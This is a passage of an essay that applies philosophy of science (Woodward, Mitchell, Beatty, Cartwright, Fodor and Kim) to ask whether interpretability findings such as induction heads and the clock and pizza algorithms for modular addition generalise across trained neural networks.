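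Generalisations that pass this test can still differ in the range of changes they hold under. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, the position of a car's accelerator pedal determines its top speed, so a driver can use the pedal to control that speed. But hills, headwinds and dirty spark plugs upset the relationship, and pressing too hard breaks the pedal. The engineering principles behind the engine hold through all of these changes, so their range is wider. Two generalisations are easy to compare when the range of one contains the range of the other. When neither does, Woodward thinks the comparison depends on which changes matter most in the science concerned. For learned mechanisms, changes of seed and size are plausible candidates, because almost every new model has a new seed and many are larger than their predecessors.

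According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange argues that this sets the bar too low, because invariance under a few interventions fails to separate laws from accidents. The objection matters more for understanding what a law is than for predicting whether the next model will have induction heads. To predict that, you need to know the range of conditions under which the generalisation holds, whether or not it counts as a law.

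### Finding the range for induction heads

"Transformers trained on text form induction heads" is not yet the kind of claim that Woodward's test applies to. It implies nothing about other architectures or other data, so it doesn't relate one change to another. Woodward discusses a similar case: men who regularly take birth control pills don't get pregnant. This is true, but the pills make no difference. Being a transformer, or training on text, might likewise make no difference to whether induction heads form. To find out what does, a researcher could change one thing at a time and check each trained network with the random-token test:

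- The seed. Train the same recipe with ten seeds. If the heads form every time, the starting weights probably don't matter for that recipe. If they form in eight runs out of ten, the generalisation has to become a statement about probability.
- Size. Widen the layers without adding any. The heads might stop forming above a certain width if bigger networks have some better way to continue repeated text.
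- Depth. Go from one layer to two, where theory already predicts a difference, and then to fifty, to see whether there is an upper limit as well.
- Data. Remove repeated passages but keep the vocabulary and grammar. If the heads no longer form, repetition is what matters, and networks trained on music might form them too.
- The optimiser. Swap it for another and tune the learning rate again. Without the retuning, the whole run might fail for reasons that have nothing to do with induction heads.

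Suppose induction heads still formed after every change except cutting the network to one layer or removing repeated sequences from the training data. The generalisation would become "transformers with at least two layers, trained on data in which sequences often repeat, form induction heads". Its range would be the training recipes that fit this description, at least within the sizes and settings tested. Unlike the original, the new version could also be used to work out how to train a network without the heads.

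Interventions have to isolate the effect of one variable. Comparing a small model from one company with a large model from another is not an intervention on size, because the data, the optimiser and much else also differ. Even in a single laboratory, adding layers also adds weights, and making the layers narrower to compensate changes the width. A researcher would need both kinds of run to separate the effect of depth from the effects of width and the number of weights.

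The factors may also interact. For example, the optimiser might matter only in deep networks, and an experiment that started with a shallow network and varied one factor at a time would miss this. Three settings each for size, depth, data and optimiser make 81 recipes, or 810 training runs with ten seeds each. That is feasible for tiny models but not for the largest ones, so claims about the largest models must rest partly on extrapolation.

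### Stability, strength and abstraction

Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, rejects the choice between laws and accidents and compares generalisations along several scales, including stability. Every scientific generalisation depends on conditions that could have been otherwise, but some conditions are much more stable than others. Mitchell puts the conservation of mass-energy near the stable end of the scale and a claim about the coins in Nelson Goodman's pocket near the other. Mendel's law of segregation, which states that half of an organism's sperm or eggs carry one member of a pair of genes and half carry the other, falls in between. It depends on conditions that evolution produced and could undo. When the conditions are less stable, you need to know more about a new case before applying the generalisation to it.

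Mitchell places "no gold sphere has a diameter greater than 100 metres" closer to the ideal of a law than Mendel's work on inheritance, because the amount of gold on Earth depends on the history of the stars and a great deal would have to be different to change it. This is a fair judgement of stability, but the example also shows why stability isn't enough. Making a sphere out of gold doesn't keep it small, so the generalisation fails Woodward's test.

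Mitchell's second scale is strength, which runs from relationships that always hold to ones that only make an outcome somewhat more likely. Induction heads might form with 60% of seeds across a wide variety of training recipes, or with every seed but only in a few recipes. A single score for how "universal" they are would hide this difference. Someone training another model with a familiar recipe needs to know the strength, and someone using an unfamiliar recipe also needs to know the stability.

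The third scale is abstraction. The atoms in haemoglobin come in different isotopes, with so many possible combinations that almost certainly no two haemoglobin molecules in your body are identical. Chemists usually ignore this because the isotopes make little difference to most reactions. Similarly, anyone who reports induction heads in two networks has decided which differences to ignore. Defining the heads by their behaviour rather than their wiring makes the generalisation apply more widely, but makes it less useful to someone who wants to find the circuit and disable it.

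### Are the products of history ever laws?

Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, argues that biology has no laws of its own, because every generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a contingent product of evolution. Beatty's examples include the Krebs cycle, a series of eight chemical reactions that most oxygen-using organisms rely on to get energy from food. Chemistry explains why the reactions occur when the right enzymes are present, but evolution explains why so many organisms make those enzymes and why some bypass two of the steps.

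You can divide the findings about induction heads in the same way. Two heads with suitable weights will continue a repeated sequence as a matter of arithmetic, and this would be true even if no network had ever learned to do it. Training produces such weights, but this is a contingent fact.

Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a tape that would end differently on each replay. Building on this comparison, Beatty describes two forms of contingency. In the weak form, a trait becomes rare because the conditions that made it common have changed. In the strong form, evolution reaches different outcomes from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, because mutations are random and a problem often has several good solutions. Both forms have counterparts in neural networks. Laboratories change their training recipes, which could make a common mechanism rare. In Chughtai and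 colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed alone changed which systems of matrices a network learned.

Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, replies that a contingent generalisation points to another that may not be contingent. Suppose that some initial conditions I caused it to be true that if P, then Q. Then there is a further generalisation:

If I obtains at one time, then [if P then Q] will hold thereafter.

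The part in brackets depends on I, but this doesn't show that the whole statement depends on anything. Sober allows laws to be mathematical truths and agrees with Beatty that there are no *empirical* laws of evolution, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks.

Beatty had already considered similar moves. Bergmann's rule states that within a warm-blooded species, populations in colder climates tend to be larger, because a large body loses heat more slowly. Adding the need to save heat to the antecedent would not turn this rule into a law, because animals can also save heat by growing thicker fur or by burrowing. To exclude these alternatives, you would have to include the animals' genes and biochemistry, and Beatty thinks the result would be chemistry, not biology. Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, adds that the single letter I stands for a complicated and unstable set of conditions,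 in which a small change could lead to a very different outcome.

Sober's reply works better for networks than for organisms. Here I is the recipe, which engineers write down and can reuse, whereas nobody can restore the conditions in which the Krebs cycle evolved. But if I includes the seed, the conditional is a mathematical truth about one computation, and Beatty would classify it as mathematics. Without the seed, the conditional may have exceptions. The recipe also depends partly on history, because the dataset can contain a vast amount of text that people wrote for their own reasons, and researchers don't know all the properties of this text that affect what a network learns.

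The most useful antecedent would therefore briefly describe the properties that make the difference, such as having two layers and repetitive data. If laboratories stop building transformers, a law like this will not become false, but it will not apply to their new systems and so will be little help in finding out what those systems contain.

*Laws of biological design* gives a different kind of counterexample. According to the Caspar-Klug theory, the shell of a spherical virus consists of 60T subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. A shell can therefore have 60, 180 or 240 subunits, but not 120. Evolution need not have produced spherical viruses, but any that exist have to follow this rule. Similarly, the standard induction circuit needs two layers. We may be able to prove more constraints like these, and they would hold even for networks that nobody has trained.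 But they only limit how a mechanism can be built, and don't show that training will produce it.

### Mechanisms without laws

Some philosophers of science, known as the new mechanists, think explanations in biology don't depend on laws. Biologists explain how a neuron passes on a signal by describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Much interpretability research gives similar explanations. The steps of the induction circuit explain why a particular model continues a repeated sequence, and would do so even if no other model had the circuit.

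Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, agree that mechanisms explain regular behaviour but argue that many of these explanations still use laws. To explain why a planet moves in an ellipse, you describe two masses at a certain distance. You also need Newton's laws, because the description alone gives no reason to expect an ellipse rather than some other path. Explaining the induction circuit similarly requires the rules for computing attention. These rules are part of the architecture, so you can establish them without surveying other networks. You can therefore explain what one network does without generalising about what networks learn, but the explanation won't tell you what to expect in another network.

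Nancy Cartwright's idea of a nomological machine is more helpful here. This is a stable arrangement of parts with stable capacities which, in a suitable environment, keeps producing the same behaviour. Many regularities that scientists record hold only because such an arrangement is in place. For example, pressing a toilet's lever makes it flush because of how the parts in the cistern fit together. By extension, you could think of a training set-up as a nomological machine that regularly produces networks with induction heads. If engineers rearranged its parts, we would have no general reason to expect the same output.

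*Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, 2018) discusses Michael Strevens's proposal that "other things being equal" refers to the mechanism that produces a regularity, even if nobody can describe that mechanism yet. The claim that transformers form induction heads, other things being equal, would then mean that they form them when the process responsible for the known cases operates properly. This claim has content only if one process is responsible for almost all of the known cases. If small models form the heads for one reason and large models for another, it isn't clear what the phrase refers to.

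People also need a way to recognise when a hedged law applies. Cartwright and colleagues answer that we learn visible signs that a system is of the right kind, which they call markers, along with cautions about what might damage it. For example, you can grow an oak from an acorn without knowing how acorns work. "A transformer with several layers, trained on ordinary text" may be a good marker for induction heads in models like today's. But the marker is reliable only while it occurs together with whatever produces the heads, and a new training recipe could separate the two.

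## When two networks have the same mechanism

To check whether a new network has induction heads, you first have to decide which differences from earlier networks to ignore. The definition of an induction head must ignore enough differences to fit more than one network, but not so many that it fits every network that can do the task.

### Different weights, same computation

Some differences between networks clearly don't matter, such as the order of the units within a layer. To see why, take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. The first unit's activation is max(0, x), so it is active only for positive inputs. The second unit's is max(0, −x), so it is active only for negative ones. The output is

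y = 3·max(0, x) + 1·max(0, −x)

For x = 2, the activations are 2 and 0 and the output is 6. For x = −2, they are 0 and 2 and the output is 2.

If we now swap the two units, with each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the incoming weights change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) and the outgoing weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3). For x = 2 the activations are now 0 and 2, but the output is still 6. The output also stays the same for every other input, because the swap only changes the order in which we add two numbers.

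*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave a network's function the same. For a plain network whose hidden layers have n₁, n₂ and so on units, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives at least n₁! × n₂! × … reorderings of its hidden units. Two hidden layers of ten units each allow about 13 trillion.

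Rescaling gives infinitely many more sets of weights that compute the same function, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes. In the example, you could double the first unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing one without changing the output, because 1.5·max(0, 2x) equals 3·max(0, x). Any other positive factor would also work.

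### Directions that match only after a rotation

Reordering moves each activation to a new place in the list, but a rotation mixes the activations together, so a direction that lay along one coordinate may be spread over hundreds. You can't freely rotate the hidden layer in the example, because max(0, ·) acts on each unit separately. The vectors a transformer keeps for each token are less constrained. As *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains, you can rotate the features one way and the weights applied to them the other way, and the two changes cancel.

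Before passing these vectors to a layer, many transformers divide each one by a measure of its length and then multiply every coordinate by its own learned gain. A rotation doesn't change the length, but it does disrupt the gains, because each gain is tied to a particular coordinate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) absorbs the gains into neighbouring weights, after which any rotation gives an equivalent model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains separate, and then usually only reordering the coordinates or changing their signs gives an equivalent model. So the list of harmless differences depends on what you treat as a fixed part of the network.

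In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether networks trained from different seeds differ by a rotation, using sparse autoencoders on nine Pythia models with 70 million weights each. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers treat these directions as candidate features. When McCann applied one model's autoencoder to another model's activations, it did worse in most layers than guessing the average activation every time. After McCann corrected for a single rotation between the two models, fitted on one batch of text, the same autoencoder captured 85% to 99% of the variation.

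McCann concludes that features and circuits are universal as "rotation-equivalence classes". On this proposal, two networks have the same feature if some rotation makes their directions match. The individual direction in either network has no special importance.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the reconstruction figures. McCann also trained small transformers to check nested brackets, and an autoencoder for one of them captured 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction might therefore show only that two sets of activations have a similar overall shape after rotation. A harder test is whether each feature is active on the same text in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which is well short of a match.

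Another result is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. Before any rotation, the autoencoders' directions matched closely across seeds, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction). A random rotation in 512 dimensions should have destroyed this match. The match may have a cause other than shared features. For example, the autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and not moved far.

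### Saying which differences to ignore

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalise the demand. They argue that anyone making a claim about a representation should specify four things: the group of transformations that make no difference to the claim, the kind of object the claim is about, the procedure that finds the object, and the property the object supposedly has. A group, in mathematics, is a set of transformations that you can combine and undo, such as all rotations.

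Suppose someone claims that the directions for "plural" and "past tense" are at right angles in two networks. They might find the plural direction by subtracting the average activation on singular words from the average on plural words, and the tense direction in the same way. Rotating the whole space or enlarging it evenly preserves right angles, but stretching it along one axis generally doesn't. The claim therefore makes sense only if you count networks that differ by a stretch as different. By contrast, a claim that one direction lies in the plane of two others remains true after stretching as well.

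A larger group of transformations makes more networks count as the same, but those networks have fewer properties in common. Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it still holds.

The architecture sets a minimum size for the group researchers can choose. An attention head uses its queries and keys only by multiplying them together. If you stretch all the queries in some direction and shrink all the keys in that direction to compensate, the angles between the keys change, but the model computes exactly what it did before. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to the angles between them. It could discard different tokens when applied to two sets of weights that compute the same function.

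Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles in those weights are real. But they add that anyone who attributes the angles to more than one training run has to show that they are stable across seeds. Without that evidence, the angles might be an accident of the run.

### Trott's five axes

A symmetry can show that two networks are the same apart from their description. Most networks that interest researchers are not that similar, and may not even have the same number of layers. Trott borrows an approach from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells in different brains by their function, gene expression, timing and connections. For neural networks, Trott proposes five axes of correspondence. Applied to induction heads, the example claims would be roughly as follows:

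- **Functional:** both networks have heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it.
- **Developmental:** these heads emerge in both after about 2 billion tokens of training.
- **Positional:** they are about halfway through the layers in both.
- **Relational:** in both, they come in the layer immediately after heads that attend to the previous token.
- **Configurational:** their weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights in both.

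Trott thinks the functional axis is "probably the only strictly necessary" one for saying that two circuits implement the same function. Evolution often produces different biological systems that do the same job, and training might too. The other axes describe further similarities, and a match on several of them makes it more plausible that two circuits really are alike.

This is reasonable as a minimum, but "function" can mean a component's effect on the output or the steps by which it produces that effect. Trott writes that induction heads share a relational structure by definition, since they belong to induction circuits. That is true only if the definition includes the circuit, which the random-token test doesn't. On the configurational axis, swapping two units can move a network to a distant region of weight space without changing anything it does, so anyone making a claim on that axis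 needs to specify which symmetries they are ignoring.

### The grain problem

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, consider two extremes for how much detail a description of a mechanism should include. At one extreme, the description is the network itself, including every weight, so only a network with identical weights fits it. At the other, the description is a single box that turns inputs into outputs, so any circuit that gives the right outputs fits.

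This creates a dilemma for anyone looking for lawlike generalisations. No two separately trained networks share a mechanism under a fine enough description, so there is nothing to generalise about. A coarse enough description gives any two networks that solve a task the same mechanism, but then the generalisation means only that networks which solve the task solve it.

Ignoring symmetries doesn't remove the first half of the dilemma. McCann compared four of the bracket-checking transformers with a fifth, and their outputs were almost identical. McCann then searched through reorderings, rotations and rescalings for the best alignment of their weights. In the worst-matching block of weights, the average squared difference was still between 0.26 and 0.30, though McCann had set a limit of 0.001 beforehand. These models had the same input and output weights, which should have made them easier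 to align.

An obvious compromise is to describe the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place good explanations of networks at the first two levels. They also require the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations from layer to layer, a requirement the single box wouldn't meet.

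But algorithms can also be described at different levels of detail. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and the other two count the numbers to find duplicates. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while a sorting and a counting algorithm scored only 0.01. The score separates sorting from counting, but researchers still have to decide whether 0.43 is high enough to treat different sorting methods, such as sorting upwards and sorting downwards, as the same algorithm. They face a similar decision about the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms that small networks use for modular addition.

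### Can a law be about a kind with several mechanisms?

Philosophers call a version of this problem multiple realisability. A property is multiply realisable if things of very different physical kinds can have it. Money can be metal, paper or an entry in a database. In a 1974 paper on the special sciences, Jerry Fodor used the example of Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. A physical description of everything that could serve as money would be an endless list of unrelated things, and no law of physics is about that list. Fodor concluded that economics can have laws about kinds that are not kinds in physics.

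Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If you examine many green samples of jade and all of them happen to be jadeite, you have learned nothing about the colour of nephrite. Kim argued that, likewise, if pain had a different physical basis in each species, there could be laws about human pain and laws about octopus pain, but not about pain in general. Fodor answered in 1997 that psychology does seem to find generalisations that hold across different physical bases, though he admitted he had no idea why they hold.

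Induction heads could turn out to be like jade, because heads that use the second algorithm for repeated text could also pass the random-token test. Suppose you disable the previous-token heads in fifty models with the standard circuit, and every model stops continuing repeated sequences. That result is no reason to expect the same of a model with the second algorithm, which may not need those heads. You could still expect its induction heads to help it predict repeated text, because the test selects for heads that do.

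So Fodor and Kim may both be right about different generalisations. A kind with several mechanisms can support predictions about effects those mechanisms share, but not about effects that depend on how each one works. Neural networks also suggest part of an answer to Fodor's puzzle. Training rewards accurate predictions however the network produces them, so different circuits can develop with the same useful effect. But training gives no similar reason to expect those circuits to respond to damage in the same way.

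### One network, many explanations

The discussion so far assumes that each network has one mechanism, which you can compare with another network's. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly by itself.

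Next, Méloux and colleagues tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. XOR can be written as "either input, but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", among many other formulas. On average, 535.8 readings per circuit were consistent with the activations, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a tiny network. They also tried starting from the algorithm, picking two candidates and searching for places in the network where each could be located. This didn't narrow the explanations to one either, because both candidates fitted perfectly, with 159 locations between them.

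Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it, and by analogy these explanations are non-identifiable. Widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. Large language models use the same weights for many tasks, so they may allow fewer rival explanations than one would expect from these figures, but nobody can search them exhaustively to find out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network still has a single ideal explanation. Even if that is right, the tests that Méloux and colleagues applied don't identify it.

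Non-identifiability makes it too easy to find a shared mechanism. If two networks each have thousands of acceptable explanations, a researcher looking for a particular algorithm may find it in both, while a colleague may find a different algorithm in each. Sun and Toneva respond by comparing sets of networks. They alter the parts of a model outside its circuit to produce variants that should still work the same way. If a model's variants resemble it no more than they resemble a second model, the two models count as having the same interpretation.

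Sun and Toneva tried this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for the task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of various sizes. The new scores mostly agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. All these models do the task and no two have the same weights, so this intermediate level of description separates networks that a description of behaviour alone would group together. The method depends on someone having already identified the circuit correctly, because otherwise the variants might not work in the same way.

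### Choosing a grain by its predictions

One way to choose a description's level of detail is to ask which interventions it should predict. If you know only that the induction circuit "continues repeated text", you can't predict what will happen when you disable the previous-token head. If you know that "one head records the previous token and a second head matches against that record", you can predict that the second head will stop finding the right place. You could also predict this from a full list of weights, along with the exact size of the effect, but the list would apply to only one network. The second description is the least detailed of the three that is sufficient for someone who wants to know which heads to disable.

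The choice still depends on a purpose, but it isn't arbitrary. Once you have chosen the interventions, you can test by experiment whether a description predicts their effects. This fits Woodward's emphasis on interventions.

Features that point in similar directions can still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) pairs features from autoencoders with different seeds and tests whether removing either feature in a pair changes the output in the same way. It recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many point in similar directions. In DINOv2, an image model, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6. McCann ran a comparable test on whole components of the bracket-checking transformers, using the effect of removing each component from one model to predict the effect in another. The correlations were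 between 0.52 and 0.69. By this standard, the models share some causal structure, but not enough for a researcher to use one as a reliable guide to another.

Predicting the effects of interventions is not enough either, unless you also restrict how you translate between the network and the description. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a standard test of whether a network implements an algorithm. You run the network on one input, replace part of its activations with values from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A function called an alignment map determines which part of the activations stands for which variable in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be as complicated as you like, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

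They also showed this in practice. Using the same task about John and Mary, they found maps that gave a perfect score to language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the score must have come from the maps. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues also found that a simpler map was enough for models that had trained longer, which suggests that the map's complexity is worth reporting along with the score.

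A claim about networks that nobody has trained yet would require researchers to fix the description, the interventions and the permitted maps before they examined a new network. If they could adjust the map afterwards, they could find the mechanism in any network, and no result could count against the generalisation.

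## How networks learn modular addition, and whether they all do it one way

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether networks trained on modular addition, a small task, all solve it in the same way. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In general, you add two whole numbers between 0 and n − 1 and subtract n if the result is n or more. The favoured answer changed from yes to no and has since moved most of the way back to yes, largely because researchers found new ways to describe the networks.

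Many of the experiments use n = 59, which gives only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add. A small network learns from some of the pairs, and researchers test it on the rest. The network scores every possible answer and predicts the highest-scoring one. Unlike with ordinary text, researchers can run the network on every possible input, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

### The clock and the pizza

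Many networks trained on addition modulo n place the numbers on a circle in activation space (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, *The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). The number a is at an angle of 2πfa/n radians, where 2π is a full turn and the whole number f is the frequency, so its coordinates are cos(2πfa/n) and sin(2πfa/n). With n = 12 and f = 1, the circle is a clock face, with 30° between neighbours. With f = 5, each number is 150° further round than the one before, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

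The clock algorithm adds the angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues found it in 2023 in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. On the clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°. The network works with coordinates, not angles, so it relies on two identities from trigonometry:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

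With u = 240° and v = 180°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

which is highest when c is correct. The identities require the network to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, and attention makes this possible.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer whose attention gave every position the same weight, so it couldn't multiply in this way. It still learned the task, using an algorithm they called the pizza. This network adds the two vectors themselves, which gives

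2cos(πf(a − b)/n) × (cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n))

The length of this sum is 2|cos(πf(a − b)/n)|. It points along half the angle of a + b or in exactly the opposite direction, and doubling its angle gives the answer in both cases. Here are four additions on the clock face that all equal 2:

| Addition | Length of the vector sum | Direction | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 30° | 60° |
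| 8 + 6 | 1.73 | 210° | 420°, the same as 60° |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 30° | 60° |
| 10 + 4 | 0 | none | none |

The network can approximately double an angle using only absolute values, each of which two units can compute as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For 8 + 6, the vector sum is x = −1.5 and y = −0.87. The new coordinates are |x| − |y| = 0.63 and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 1.22, which give an angle of about 63°. The exact angle is 60°, but 2 is still the nearest hour. Trained networks use more complicated versions of the same idea.

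The pizza fails on the last row of the table. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their vectors cancel. The same happens with 9 and 3, so the network can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 9 + 3, although the answers are 2 and 0. More generally, the pizza's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πf(a − b)/n)|, so they are close to zero when two numbers are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the additions right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

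### From one algorithm to several

Chughtai and colleagues presented the clock as one case of the matrix algorithm they had found in networks that combine rearrangements, before anyone had described the pizza. In modular addition, the matrix for a number rotates the plane by that number's angle, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The final step takes the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For a rotation through 2πf(a + b − c)/n, the trace is 2cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), twice the clock's score. A frequency in modular addition therefore corresponds to a system of matrices in the rearrangement task.

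All of Chughtai and colleagues' networks appeared to use this algorithm, but the systems of matrices they learned varied from seed to seed. The transformers consistently learned fewer systems than the simpler networks, despite having more weights. The researchers had expected networks to learn simpler matrices more often, but simplicity didn't fully explain which systems they learned. For rearrangements of five objects, for example, two of the systems use four-by-four matrices, and the networks learned one much more often than the other.

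The pizza algorithm cast doubt on even this loose agreement. To identify which algorithm a network used, Zhong and colleagues measured how independent its score for the right answer was of the difference between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the network with uniform attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also measured whether small changes to the two inputs affected the scores in the same way, as they should in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock.

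Zhong and colleagues then mixed uniform and learned attention in different proportions, in one-layer transformers between 32 and 512 units wide. Networks learned the pizza when their attention was mostly uniform and the clock when it was mostly learned, with a fairly sharp change between the two. In wider networks, the change happened at a higher proportion of learned attention. They suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. In Woodward's terms, they found a boundary of the clock's range.

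So networks trained on the same data could learn different algorithms after a small change to the setup, and other researchers read this as a counterexample to universality. The networks may have learned other algorithms too. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or complicated three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left identifying these networks' algorithms for later work.

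### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm in different ways. The paper compares this with breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a network of connections. Programmers can write breadth-first search with different data structures, which changes the compiled code but not the algorithm.

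Their proposed algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. In the earlier example of 8 + 6, the total leaves a remainder of 2 when you divide it by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when you divide it by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

Such a list is called a coset. A unit can pick out a coset if its activation is a wave that repeats after a whole number of steps. With n = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the unit responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With n = 67, the same wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the responses to 6, 12 and 18 drift apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that are close together on a unit's circle an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate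 coset, and only the right answer gets strong support from every frequency.

They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, over a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, the total input to most units (before the unit sets negative values to zero) closely matched the formula

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. Replacing the units with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged across much of that range. Nanda and colleagues had described the units as combining products of waves from the start, but McCracken and colleagues found that the products appear mainly in the later layers of deeper transformers.

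The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose each frequency contributes at most one point to an answer's score, and the m frequencies are random. Then with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm points, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, five frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance of a lead of half a point. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and so did the number of frequencies in the trained networks. The one known exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use about n/2 frequencies, all that are available. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

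### Discs and tori

Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They considered all the first-layer units that share a frequency and asked what shape their inputs trace out as a and b vary. Write θₐ and θ_b for the angles of the two numbers. If a unit has the same phase φ for both, its input is

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

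The brackets on the right contain the two coordinates of the pizza's vector sum. Every unit in the group is a weighted combination of these two numbers, so together the units trace out a disc. If the phases differ, the combination needs four numbers: cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b.

The paper's theorem makes this precise. It mainly assumes that the units follow the wave formula, that the phases for a and b come from the same probability distribution, and that the phases aren't confined to a few isolated values. The shape is then almost certainly a disc if the two phases are equal in every unit, and a torus otherwise. The clock's representation, in which the angles have already been added, can't occur in this layer under these assumptions.

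The researchers tested the theorem on four architectures with n = 59. One adds the embeddings of a and b before the hidden layer, one concatenates them, and the other two are the transformers with uniform and with learned attention. If the activations form a disc, two directions in activation space should account for nearly all the variation. If they form a torus, four directions should share it about equally. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the network that adds its inputs and in both transformers. Four directions accounted for about 25% each in the network that concatenates its inputs. Both transformers were Zhong and colleagues' own published models, so even their clock network contained a disc.

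The researchers then measured the phases in hundreds of networks. The difference between the two kinds of transformer was several times smaller than the difference between either kind and the networks that concatenate their inputs. In networks with two or three layers, the later layers of all four architectures tended to form a circle that encodes the answer. The researchers conclude that networks may learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it, since flattening a torus in the right way gives a disc.

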